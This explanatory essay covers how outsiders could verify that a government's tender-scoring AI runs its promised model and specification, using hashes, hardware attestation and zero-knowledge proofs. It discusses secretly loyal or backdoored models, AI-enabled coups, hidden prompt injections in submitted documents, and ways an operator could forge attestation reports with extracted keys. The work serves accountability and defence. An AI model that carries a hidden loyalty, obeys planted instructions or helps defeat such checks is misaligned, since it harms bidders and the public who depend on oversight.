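# Attestation and proof of training: how outsiders could check that a governing AI runs its promised specification

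## What a ruler would have to show, and what outsiders can check

Attestation and proof of training are techniques for giving outsiders evidence about an AI system that they cannot inspect themselves. In attestation, a machine's processor signs a report on the software the machine has loaded. A proof of training is evidence that a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which together with the code determine what it computes) came from a declared procedure and declared data. Companies already use attestation, mostly to reassure customers who rent computers in data centres. Proof of training is less developed. Both become politically useful once a government hands decisions about contracts, benefits or permits to a governing AI, a system whose outputs decide, formally or in practice, how public power is used.

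Nobody can observe a ruler's intentions, and one who means to enrich his relatives will say the same things in public as one who means to award contracts fairly. A ruler can also publish a specification, a document that sets out how the AI should behave, and promise that the AI will apply it to everyone. That promise restrains him only to the extent that someone would notice a breach. If nobody would, a corrupt ruler will publish a specification as readily as an honest one, because he risks nothing by doing so.

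OpenAI and Anthropic already publish specifications for their models. Alan Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the public benefits from these documents only if it also has evidence that the models comply. Without that evidence, people may trust a model that ignores its specification or avoid one that follows it. A developer could also respond to criticism by editing the document without changing the model, which would be the most convenient option for a ruler. Even with companies, outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

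Suppose a ministry receives 100,000 tenders (firms' offers for public contracts) a year, and an AI scores each one out of 100. The published specification gives up to 60 points for price, 25 for quality and 15 for the firm's delivery record. The firm's ownership does not count. A road builder scores 71, loses to a rival with 74, and wants to know whether the AI applied these rules to both firms. Such a case is plausible, since Albania put an AI system called Diella in charge of public tenders in 2025.

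### The check that automation removes

Before the AI arrived, officials' ability to resist improper orders protected the road builder, though the company probably never thought about it. If the minister told a procurement officer to raise the score of a cousin's bid, the officer could stall, ask for the order in writing, or call a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a long study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, treats such reluctance as one of the main checks on power throughout history. Even dictators need people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse. If a head of state replaces those people with AI systems that obey only him, the check is gone. Forethought worries most about this happening in the military, but it also singles out civilian bodies whose job is to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

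Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when various military commanders refused orders, and says their refusal probably prevented something worse. It adds that the friction of a large bureaucracy has always made it slow and difficult for a leader to impose his will.

Forethought argues that an AI system that reliably does as it is told can still be dangerous: "even a perfectly aligned AI loyally serving a coup-staging principal is catastrophic", where the principal is whoever's wishes the system serves. Knowing that the ministry's scoring system is obedient therefore doesn't reassure outsiders such as the road builder. They need to know whether it keeps to the published document even when the minister would rather it didn't.

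Loyalty to the minister could be written openly into the system's instructions, where any auditor could read it, or it could be secret. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an orientation towards advancing a specific actor's interests that is deliberately instilled in a model and not disclosed to its operators, auditors or users. A model with a narrow secret loyalty might add points to a tender only when it contains a certain phrase, while one with a broad loyalty might assess every tender for its value to the ruling party.

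The point about refusal already applies to a tender office, because even a modest scoring model that replaces a roomful of procurement officers removes their discretion. Forethought's coup scenarios assume AI that surpasses the top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence, which Forethought says is well beyond the systems of the study's time. Human discretion was never a very good safeguard, though, since officials also take bribes and many have carried out unlawful orders without objecting. Forethought acknowledges that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they reason in text and leave records that other systems can search for suspicious behaviour.

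Whether the public gains from that depends on who can read the records. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid the AI company from keeping any data, that legislatures often lack access and expertise, and that much of the work in the most sensitive fields is secret. Evidence of a breach also stops nothing until somebody with power acts on it, whereas an officer who refuses an order stops the act, at least for a while.

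### Hashes, signatures and commitments

The simplest remedy would be for the ministry to publish everything, including the model's weights, and let anyone re-run the scoring. The ministry could reasonably object that firms could tune their tenders to the model, that the company that built it would lose its trade secrets, and that bidders would see their rivals' prices and methods. Most verification techniques are therefore designed to let a prover (the party making a claim about the system) convince a verifier (the party checking it) without disclosing the confidential material. Here the ministry is the prover, and the verifier may be the road builder, an auditor, a court or a newspaper.

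A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same hash. If the ministry prints the hash of its specification in the official gazette in January, the road builder can download the text in June, compute its hash at home and see whether a word has changed. The weights are harder to check because computing their hash requires the file, which the ministry is keeping to itself, so somebody or something else has to confirm the hash.

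A digital signature lets someone vouch for a message. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a value from the message. Anybody can check that value with the public key, but nobody else could have made it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key endorsed exactly these bytes, but a signed score can still be false. The ministry cannot disown what it signed, however, and if two firms hold different specifications that it signed for the same day, they have proof of double-dealing.

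A commitment is a published value that fixes data while keeping it hidden. To commit to a message *m*, the prover picks a long random number *r* and publishes *c* = H(*m*, *r*), where H is a hash function. To open the commitment later, the prover reveals *m* and *r*, and the verifier recomputes *c* to check that it matches. The random number keeps others from finding *m* by guessing. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so if the ministry hashed the score alone, anyone could hash all 101 and see which one matched.

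The ministry can commit to the whole year's work with one published value, using a Merkle tree. It hashes each of the 100,000 records, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains, which it publishes. To check that its own record is included, the road builder needs that record and 17 other hashes (2 to the power of 17 is 131,072, enough for all the records), and it learns nothing about its rivals' prices.

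None of this makes the committed data true. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for auditing training, describes a dishonest prover that controls the hardware, software and dataset and knows the rules of the audit. Before committing, the prover can run whatever it likes, and it can then commit to evidence that does not match what it ran. After that, it cannot change the committed objects or predict which of them the auditors will pick. The audit therefore depends heavily on the prover committing before the random draw. If a ministry learned beforehand which 200 tenders the auditors would examine, it could score those honestly and cheat on the rest.

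### Six links from text to act

Six links connect the published document to the signed road contract, and the ministry can break its promise at any of them. One link contains the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user's input.

| Link | How the ministry could cheat there | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification text | Change the text after the tenders are in, or show different readers different versions | A signed hash in a public record |
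| Training | Teach the model, through chosen examples, to prefer certain firms | Training records that auditors re-run in part; inspection of the data |
| Weights | Let auditors test one model and put another into service | A hash of, or commitment to, the weights; behavioural audits of that same file |
| Running software and system prompt | Add a line to the instructions that favours twelve named firms | A signed report from the hardware |
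| Output in one case | Alter a score, feed in a doctored tender, or repeat the run until the answer suits | Mathematical proofs about a single run; re-running and statistical tests; receipts for the input |
| Act of the state | Give the contract to somebody other than the top scorer | Contract registers, courts, the press |

A verifier can check both training and single outputs by re-running a sample of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a verifier who randomly picks adjacent snapshots of a model saved during training and repeats the training between them to see whether the first leads to the second. For a model in use, the verifier re-runs a random sample of its answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a hardware method for checking single outputs, in which the model runs inside a sealed part of a processor so that a third party can confirm that a given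 answer came from a given model.

Attestation is closer to practical use than proof of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty hardware mechanisms for feasibility and put attestation on existing commercial hardware in the near term, while proof of training still requires research and development. This is a problem for the road builder, since a secret loyalty would most naturally be introduced during training.

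The system prompt is easy to change. Chan notes that in July 2025 an unauthorised change to the prompt led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make frequent antisemitic comments. A hash of the weights would not catch such a change. Chan suggests that developers have their hardware sign a report on the prompt in use, so that outsiders can compare it with the published one, though this might slow the model down. Even a perfect match would not show that the model follows its specification. A system prompt is largely operational detail, such as which tools the model may use, whereas the specification is written for human readers and the model may never see it while it works.

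The evidence for each link must also be about the same model. Otherwise, an inspector could hold an excellent training record for one model and an excellent hardware report about another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts that would tie the model in service to one that has already passed a check on its training or behaviour.

No receipt can prove that the weights implement the specification. The ministry can publish a hash of each, but the hashes don't show that billions of numbers do what a few pages of prose describe. Chan points out that a published specification is unlikely to mention a secret loyalty, so a model could follow every line of it and still have one. Pressure to prove compliance may also make specifications worse, because vague rules are easier to satisfy. If the ministry lets its AI award ten points for "strategic importance" without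 defining the term, the ministry can pass every technical check and still favour whoever it likes.

The cryptographic proof covers only the steps up to the score. The ministry can still cancel the competition, overrule the result or award the contract without using the AI. Even if every step up to the score checks out, the road builder is assured only of procedural regularity, meaning that one rule, announced beforehand, governed every decision, though the rule itself may be bad.

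### When the operator is the suspect

Attestation developed to solve a different problem. A bank rents a machine in a cloud company's data centre and fears that the company, or another tenant, might look at its data. The processor isolates the bank's program from the machine's operator and sends the bank a signed report on what is running. The chip maker shares the bank's interest in protecting the data, and the operator could lose its business if it broke the bank's trust.

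In the ministry's case, the operator is the party under suspicion and has the machine in its own basement. Ansari, citing the research institute RAND, notes that the security features of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, were designed for clouds shared by many customers and do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. The industry generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

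Ansari groups attackers by their resources. Commercial firms will mostly attack software, such as weakly protected firmware. Richer groups outside government can buy equipment that reads secrets from a chip's power consumption or disrupts its checks with sudden changes in voltage. States can open a chip in a laboratory and edit its circuits. Ansari is somewhat reassured that nobody can do this to thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari proposes a standard like that of nuclear inspection, under which attacks may be possible as long as they leave traces.

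Both reassurances are weaker for a system in the ministry's basement. Ansari is considering treaties on training very large models, which takes thousands of chips. A hundred thousand tenders a year is about one every five minutes, which a handful of machines, perhaps even one, could probably handle, so the state would have to open very few chips. The traces help only inspectors who can get into the building, and the ruler controls access.

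Suppliers remain a risk. Ansari considers the gravest threat from states to be a backdoor, a hidden weakness inserted when a chip is designed, made or packaged, which then spreads through a whole production run. A small country that buys foreign chips has little influence over their maker, while the United States has more, and also has influence over the companies that build the models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* lists some sources of that influence: Pentagon agreements in 2025 with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million, export licences for chips, antitrust enforcement, and the security approvals a product needs before agencies can buy it. The bodies now placed to test models for hidden loyalties sit in the same executive branch, which has no incentive to look for a bias in its own favour. The foundation argues that no official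 even has to order such a bias, because firms that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants.

That argument is about means and motive, and the foundation cites no case of an administration planting a loyalty in a model. Its nearest precedent is the pressure Biden officials put on social media companies over pandemic posts. Two courts thought that pressure was probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The stakes are growing regardless. *AI Integrity*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily.

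A ruler also writes the law, so he can classify the weights, license only friendly auditors or make it an offence to probe the system. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it thinks those that other powerful parties hold or would fight to keep are hard to remove alone. It is prudent for the road builder to assume that the ministry controls the machine, the building, the staff and the law, knows how each test works, and may be able to pressure its suppliers. Such a ministry still cannot forge a signature without the key, find a second text that matches an old hash, or take back a value that thousands of bidders copied down in January.

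## Signed reports from the hardware

When the ministry signs a statement about its own software, the road builder learns only what the ministry is willing to claim. Remote attestation instead uses a signing key kept inside the processor, where no program the ministry installs should be able to read it. The processor signs a report on the software the machine has loaded with this key, and the road builder's lawyer can check the report from another country.

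The technique needs a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's own operator. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, isolates a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain how it works in *AMD SEV-SNP*, starting with the silicon. They work for Confidential.ai, which makes attestation tools, but they are frank about the technique's limits. Intel's equivalent, TDX, works similarly.

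### From the fuses to the signature

During manufacturing, AMD stores a secret in tiny fuses in each chip. A small security processor on the chip derives a signing key from that secret and the version numbers of the chip's firmware, its low-level software. Each chip has its own key, which changes when the firmware is updated. AMD signs a certificate for each key with an intermediate key, and signs the intermediate key with a root key that it keeps in secure hardware. Anyone with a reliable copy of AMD's public root key can follow the signatures down to a particular chip.

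When the ministry starts the virtual machine, the security processor measures the contents as they go into memory. It works through them page by page (a page is a small block of memory), and for each page it computes

new measurement = H(previous measurement, H(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

where H is the hash function SHA-384. Because each value goes into the next, the final launch measurement depends on every byte and on the order of loading. It typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, the core of the operating system, the files and settings it needs at start-up, and the point at which the processor begins to execute. To include the scoring program as well, engineers can pack it into the start-up files, or put its hash there along with code that checks the program against the hash.

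The verifier then sends a fresh random number, which the running program places in a 64-byte field of the report. The report also contains the launch measurement, the firmware versions, the chip's identity and several security settings. The security processor signs the whole report, which is about a kilobyte long. Without the random number, the ministry could answer every query with a report saved from when it was running the approved software.

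The verifier downloads the chip's certificate from AMD, follows the chain of signatures, and checks that AMD has not revoked the certificate. These steps establish only that a genuine AMD chip signed the report, which could still describe the wrong program. The verifier must therefore also compare the launch measurement with the approved hash. It must confirm that the debugging mode is off and that the report contains the verifier's own random number, and it must reject firmware with known flaws.

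To get a reference value, somebody has to build the software from its source code, and every build must be identical to the last byte. Even a date stamp inserted by the build tools is enough to prevent a match. Outsiders learn very little from a match if nobody outside the ministry can repeat the build, or if the ministry alone decides which values count as approved.

Even when outsiders compute the reference value themselves, it only identifies the program and doesn't show whether the program can be trusted. Asad and colleagues point out that a program with a backdoor produces a valid measurement. The measurement also describes the machine only at start-up. If the scoring program has a bug that lets a specially made tender take control of it, the ministry can exploit that bug after launch without changing the measurement.

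### Graphics processors, weights and prompts

The virtual machine runs on the CPU, the computer's main processor, but a large language model does nearly all its arithmetic on GPUs, separate chips with their own memory. If only the CPU produced a report, the ministry could leave the attested program unchanged and alter the weights on their way to an unprotected GPU. A report from the GPU alone would show that a genuine Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode, but not which program was sending it work.

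*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how Intel's and Nvidia's protections work together. The GPU starts in a protected state. The CPU and GPU encrypt the data they exchange, as do GPUs that share a model. The remote verifier receives an Intel report on the virtual machine and an Nvidia report on the GPU, and the GPU releases the keys for the encrypted session only after the reports pass verification. The virtual machine typically verifies the GPU and then extends its protected area to include it, according to *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026). The evidence about the GPU is therefore only as good as the evidence about the CPU.

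Neither report automatically covers the weights. The launch measurement leaves out anything the machine loads after start-up, and the weights are usually a very large file loaded from disk later. Engineers can write the approved hash of the weights into the image that the chip measures, along with code that hashes the file when it loads and stops if the two hashes differ. Anyone who replaces the weights must then also replace the hash in the image, which changes the launch measurement. Alternatively, the measured program can hash whatever weights it receives and put the result in the report's 64-byte field for the verifier to read. Both methods rely on the program to hash the weights correctly, so someone independent has to read its code.

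The system prompt also needs to be part of the measured image, so that adding a line favouring twelve named firms changes the measurement. If the program instead fetches the prompt from a settings file that nobody has hashed, the ministry can add the line and every report will still match.

Other false data can get past attestation too. The ministry's specification gives up to 15 points for a firm's delivery record, which the AI presumably gets from a government database. If someone enters three late bridges that the road builder never built, the attested program will score the false record exactly as the rules require. The ministry could log a hash of the entry it used and send the road builder a copy of the entry, so the firm could at least see the error and dispute it.

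### What the losing bidder would check

Agencies that use AI to help score applications for research grants have almost the same problem as the tender office. They want to keep the model and the detailed scoring rules from applicants, who would otherwise tailor their applications to the model, but applicants need to know that the agency used the rules it declared. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes attestation to meet both needs. The paper presents a design, but no working system or measurements.

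When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest containing the hashes of the model, the rubric (the scoring rules), the prompt template and the software that runs the model. It enters the manifest in a transparency log, a public record whose keeper can add entries but cannot change or remove them without detection. The hashes serve as the reference values, and because the agency logged them in advance, it cannot later pretend that it approved a different configuration.

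Software then cleans each application, because applicants can hide instructions in a document, such as white text on a white page that tells the model to award full marks. The software removes invisible content, records anything suspicious in a report, and hashes both the original file and the cleaned text. The TEE scores the cleaned text and signs a bundle of evidence before the score leaves the protected area.

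The road builder is not connected to the machine when the AI scores its tender, so it cannot send a random number at that moment. It can use the signature on the bundle instead. Each time the TEE starts, it creates a new signing key, which the attestation report certifies. Months later, the road builder can check that the key used to sign its score belonged to a properly attested launch.

Applied to the tender office, the bundle gives a losing bidder this checklist:

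| Field in the bundle | What the road builder compares it with | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware signature and certificates | The manufacturer's root key and list of revoked certificates | A genuine chip signed the report, unless its key has leaked |
| Measurement of model, rubric, prompt and software | The manifest in the public log | The machine loaded the approved configuration |
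| Hash of the original file | The firm's own copy of its tender | The ministry recorded the document that the firm sent |
| Hash of the cleaned text | The result of running the same cleaning software on that copy | Nobody cut or added text before scoring |
| Hash of the model's full input | A hash of the prompt, rubric and cleaned text, which an auditor may have to compute | The model received these texts and nothing else |
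| Output and its hash | The score and reasons in the rejection letter | Nobody altered the result afterwards |
| Timestamp from an outside authority | The dates of the competition | The ministry had the result before the firm complained |

The road builder also wants to know whether the AI treated the rival bidder the same way. If the ministry publishes the configuration measurement for every scored tender, the road builder can check whether the measurements for the two tenders match without seeing the rival's tender.

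The second line of the table is much weaker if the rubric is secret. The road builder can confirm that the hash in its bundle matches the one in the log, but it can't tell whether the rubric gives 60 points for price, as the published specification promises, or 40. To settle that, either the ministry must publish the rubric or an independent auditor must read it and confirm that it agrees with the specification. Bicakci accepts that a flawed rubric or a biased model can pass every check. Bicakci would also prefer an independent body to keep the manifest, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest. The design leaves the final funding decision to a panel of people.

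The checklist has another gap, which matters more if the ministry intends to cheat. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so two honest runs on the same tender can give different scores. A ministry that wanted the road builder to lose could score the company's tender five times and keep the lowest result, and the bundle for that run would be genuine. Fixing the random choices in the measured configuration would help, as would requiring the log to contain every run.

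For this purpose, a tender office could adapt a system that Shiina and colleagues built to protect the private data of people who use AI agents. Before any of a user's data leaves the TEE, the software must log its exact contents, its recipient and the reason for sending it, and wait for confirmation that the log has accepted the entry. If the scoring program worked this way, every score would be in the log before any official saw it, and a reader of the log would find all five runs. Logging added only about 0.4% to the time that agents took on a standard set of tasks.

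They also describe how an operator can cheat by running two logs, writing the awkward entries to one and showing users the other. Both logs can run the approved software and pass attestation. In their system, each log creates its own identifying key inside a TEE, and the AI service includes that key in its attested connection, so users can check that they are reading the log the service writes to. For tenders, the ministry could print the log's public key in the official gazette.

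### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid measured how much the protection slows a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 GPUs. They ran the same models from the same disks with the protections on and then off. For a model with 229 billion weights, protection reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. But on a single GPU with unadjusted software, it reduced another model's throughput by 34% to 39%.

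That larger loss comes mainly from the GPU waiting for data to be copied. Software normally copies each new piece of text from the GPU to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step, but under protection the GPU had to stand idle until the copy was finished. Software patches let the copying and the work overlap again, and in tests of another model at various loads, the patched software lost less than 1%.

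Protection also slows the instructions that software sends to the GPU. Each instruction to start a piece of work took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the instruction must pass through an encrypted channel. A model producing text may send about 185 such instructions at every step, which adds more than two milliseconds per step. Software can avoid nearly all of this delay by recording the whole step once and replaying it with a single instruction. In a stripped-down test, this cut the protected run from 2.41 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times.

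Traffic among GPUs is harder to speed up, because the chips must encrypt all of it. This affects tender scoring in particular, since the model reads a long document and writes a short verdict. With about 1,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one), the loss was around 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens and about 1% when it wrote 2,048. Engineers can reduce this traffic by dividing the model among the GPUs differently. In one such arrangement, a different model reading 32,000 tokens and writing 256 lost only 1.9%. For training under protection, the loss was 10% to 13%, which a ministry would have to budget for if it also wanted attested training.

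The two researchers assumed the system was secure, and they did not time the attestation or the start-up. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has an interest in reporting small losses, as does Nvidia, whose figures are similar. Still, even a 14% loss would matter little to an office that scores one tender every five minutes.

An earlier, much slower prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), aims to prevent a developer from showing auditors one model and serving another. The developer loads its encrypted weights into a TEE and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the test and signs a record containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score. A TEE that serves the public then checks the hash of the weights it receives against that record and does not start if they differ.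 Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model. For the road builder, this would link the model that scored its tender to a behavioural audit.

They ran the prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines on CPUs in Amazon's cloud, with no GPU. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight to save memory. Per 100,000 tokens, they paid $5.80 with the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of CPU cores without it, and $0.12 on a GPU. They give the cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the second figure seems to leave out the enclave, since it is about the ratio of $2.61 to $0.12. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of the GPU.

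It was also slow, at 1.84 tokens a second against 202 on the GPU. At that rate, a 500-token explanation of a score takes four and a half minutes. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, a gap the researchers attributed to compression and a shorter context. A ministry that compressed its model to fit a TEE would therefore have to audit the compressed version. Schnabl and colleagues had the TEE compress the model and sign the hashes of both versions, which shows where the compressed model came from but not that it behaves like the original. Most of the overhead comes from using CPUs, and the researchers estimated that suitable GPUs could reduce it to about five times. The Blackwell measurements suggest that it can now be far lower.

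### Forged reports

Anyone who extracts an attestation key from a chip can use it to sign any report. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting such keys from Intel servers that Intel's own checks classed as up to date and fully trusted. With one of these keys, the researchers could sign false reports for software running on any machine, outside any TEE. They needed physical access to a server, but their equipment cost less than $1,000, and they think a hobbyist could carry out the attack. Earlier research had put the price of comparable equipment at about $170,000.

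They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running unprotected work, by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. If the CPU's report is forged, nothing reliable connects the GPU's report to the machine doing the work. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a defence against earlier attacks of this type. In Bicakci's design, the key that signs each score would be kept in the same kind of protected environment.

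A dishonest ministry could use these results without touching the server that inspectors know about. It buys another server of an approved type and extracts its key. Then it scores tenders on an ordinary computer, with a line in the system prompt that favours the cousin's firm, and uses the key to sign reports that list the approved hashes. Every comparison in the road builder's table succeeds. The manufacturer could revoke the key's certificate, but only after learning that the key had leaked.

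Some attacks do not require physical access to the chip. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to attack Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. They extracted the root secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. AMD had made the keys depend on the firmware version so that a chip running old, flawed firmware could not pass for an updated one. But an attacker with the root secret can compute the key for any version, so a report from these chips cannot be trusted even if it shows up-to-date firmware.

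The attack requires control of the machine's software and firmware. The ministry has that control as operator, and SEV-SNP was supposed to be secure even against someone who has it. Shen and Qin reported the extraction to AMD in April 2026. AMD's expert thought no action was necessary, because the attack first has to exploit a weakness that AMD had already disclosed. Verifiers therefore have to protect themselves, most simply by refusing all reports from Milan chips.

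Intel and AMD treat the physical attack as outside the scope of what their products promise. Asad and colleagues explain that in a typical cloud, the same company runs the software and owns the building, and customers trust it not to attack the chips even though they don't trust it as the software's operator. Chuang and colleagues advise that "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

Like a cloud provider, the ministry holds the hardware that the road builder has to trust. Attestation therefore offers good protection against junior officials, outside hackers and honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model, but little against a ministry that has decided to cheat and has a competent engineer.

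### Moving, sharing or sealing the machine

One reply is to make the ministry prove that the machine is somewhere the ministry cannot tamper with it. An ordinary report identifies the software and the chip but not the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds a second signature from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip whose certificate comes from the owner of the data centre. The TPM and the TEE each measure the start-up process, and the verifier checks that the measurements agree and belong to the same machine. This is meant to stop an operator from running the program at home while using TPM evidence from an uncompromised machine elsewhere. The researchers built the system on Intel servers in Google's cloud. It could not yet work on AMD's chips, which did not record enough measurements after start-up.

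The arrangement relies on the data centre's owner not to tamper with its own hardware. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain from such an attack. That is plausible where the company has thousands of customers and no interest in who builds a road. If the ministry owns the data centre, it issues the location certificates itself, so they are worthless as evidence against it. Renting from a domestic company is better because the company would have to cooperate in the fraud, but the state may also be its regulator and largest customer. A foreign company would be harder to pressure, but many governments would refuse to send confidential tenders abroad, sometimes for good reasons.

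A leaked key is also a problem for Proof of Cloud, whose security proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. A ministry with a key from another machine could try to forge a report that agrees with a genuine TPM in a rented server. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter remedy, accepting reports only from a list of particular chips in known, secure places. The ministry's key would then be useless because the chip it came from would not be on the list. Verifiers using such a list must insist on reports that identify the chip, since AMD also lets cloud companies sign with keys that conceal its identity.

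Several parties could share custody instead. The ministry might run one machine, the national audit office a second and a university a third, each scoring every tender. To falsify a score without detection, the ministry would have to corrupt all three. Schnabl and colleagues make a related suggestion, that parties run each step on several makers' hardware and decide later which attestation to trust, but they note that one broken TEE is then enough to expose the secret weights or test questions. With tenders, bidders' prices could leak from each additional machine. Shared custody also works only if the custodians are independent of one another. A ruler who appoints the head of the audit office and the rector of the university may in effect control all three machines.

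Sealing the machine is less disruptive. Inspectors could lock it in a case that shows any attempt to open it, following Ansari's idea that hardware need not resist every attack as long as an attack leaves traces. The inspectors would have to receive the machine before the ministry did, because a seal can't protect a key that has already been extracted. They would also need the list of approved chips, since the ministry could otherwise leave the sealed machine untouched and forge reports with a key from an unsealed one. Someone must also be allowed to return and check the seal. If the ministry cancels that inspection, the public at least learns of the cancellation, which may be the most useful thing a seal can provide.

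Newer hardware will help somewhat. After an earlier attack, AMD updated its firmware to check for one form of memory tampering at start-up, and its reports now list which defences are active, so a verifier can reject machines that lack them. But Chuang and colleagues' attack worked on the newest generations they tried. Intel told them that an update could not change how its existing processors encrypt memory, and the researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A lasting fix requires a new design for encrypting large amounts of memory, which they say still needs research. A ministry that buys servers this year will probably be using vulnerable hardware for several years.

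### Trusting the manufacturer

Even in a sealed box on neutral ground, the report can be trusted only as far as the company that certified the chip. AMD decides which keys count as belonging to real AMD chips. If it certified a key that existed only in a file, whoever held the file could sign reports for machines that did not exist, and the road builder could not tell. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. They think the result is easier to examine, which is fair because the assumptions are few and public, but the road builder still has to accept those assumptions without being able to test them.

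The Attestable Audits prototype concentrated trust further than usual, because Amazon both supplied the secure hardware and ran the cloud that hosted it. Schnabl and colleagues also relied on memory encryption to keep out attackers with physical access. Chuang and colleagues' results on Intel and AMD chips make that a poor assumption in general, though the team did not report testing Amazon's system.

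Bicakci recommends using TEEs from more than one manufacturer for important decisions, so that one dishonest or careless company cannot undermine all the evidence. If a small country's tender office produced reports from two foreign manufacturers' chips, the road builder could reasonably assume that neither company had forged a certificate to help the minister's cousin. But AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all based in California, so a second manufacturer adds much less assurance when the suspected government is that of the United States.

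## Mathematical proofs that a decision came from the promised model

With attestation, the road builder has to trust the chip, its manufacturer, and anyone who can get into the server room. A mathematical proof removes the need for that trust. The ministry can run its model on any machine, even one it has tampered with, and the road builder checks the result by doing arithmetic on its own laptop. If the ministry used different weights, it has no practical way to produce a proof that passes. But the ministry has to do far more computing, and the extra computing still largely determines which models the method can cover.

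### A rule fixed in advance and proved in each case

The idea of asking governments for such proofs is older than large language models. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) considered agencies that use software to choose taxpayers for audit or to award visas by lottery. Under their approach, an agency commits to its decision rule before it decides any cases. It then proves, for each decision, that it applied that rule, without having to disclose it.

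Many legal scholars thought that agencies should publish their source code. Kroll and colleagues object that people could tune their cases to a published rule, and that code reveals little about a machine-learning system, whose rule lies in numbers learned from data. Even someone who has read the whole rule can't tell from it whether the agency used it in her case or an official picked her out on a whim. Likewise, the road builder couldn't tell from a published model whether that model produced its score of 71.

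The proofs can secure procedural regularity, the consistent use of a rule announced beforehand. Kroll and colleagues divide it into four guarantees, which carry over to the tender office:

| Guarantee | In the tender office |
|---|---|
| The same rule produced every decision | The ministry used one set of weights and one prompt for the road builder and its rival |
| The agency fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom it would affect | The commitment appeared in the gazette before the competition opened |
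| The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision | Running the model on the same tender gives 71 again |
| No interested party controls the random choices | The ministry cannot pick the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words |

The article emphasizes random choices because they let an official score a tender several times and keep the result they want. The official can then defend any outcome that some random value could have produced, however unlikely it was. A tender office can avoid this problem by making the model always choose the most probable next word. If the office wants randomness, it can derive the random numbers from a public draw held after tenders close and include them in the proof.

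Fixing the rule in advance protects bidders less than it protects entrants in a visa lottery. The ministry may not know in January who will bid, but it knows that the minister's cousin owns a road firm. Kroll and colleagues point out that a tax rule could single out one person without naming anybody, by adding weight to a certain postal code, gender and month of birth. A scoring model could likewise single out the cousin's firm by favouring firms founded in 2011 with an office in a certain district.

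Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good, but they think the same techniques can prove that some promises about its substance were kept, such as a lender's promise to ignore race. The ministry could prove that its model never received a field for the firm's ownership. But the tender contains the directors' names, and the model may infer from them who owns the firm.

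### What the proof states

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a decision by a language model, the statement is

output = f(committed weights, input)

where f is the public procedure that turns weights and text into an answer. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, use this form, with the weights as the prover's secret. They had companies in mind that might quietly serve a smaller model to save money, but the statement is the same for a ministry that swaps models to help a friend.

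Without the commitment, the ministry would prove only that some set of weights gives the road builder a score of 71, and it could easily construct weights that give any firm any score. Because the ministry published the commitment in January, the proof ties the 71 to the weights it fixed then. The ministry must also publish or commit to the prompt, since the prompt is part of the input.

The proof can also hide the input, so the road builder can check its rival's score without seeing any of the rival's prices. Matching attestation reports did not allow this. Suppose the ministry commits to every tender at the deadline. It can then prove that the same model, with the same prompt, gave the rival's committed tender a 74. The rival can check that the committed document is the one it sent.

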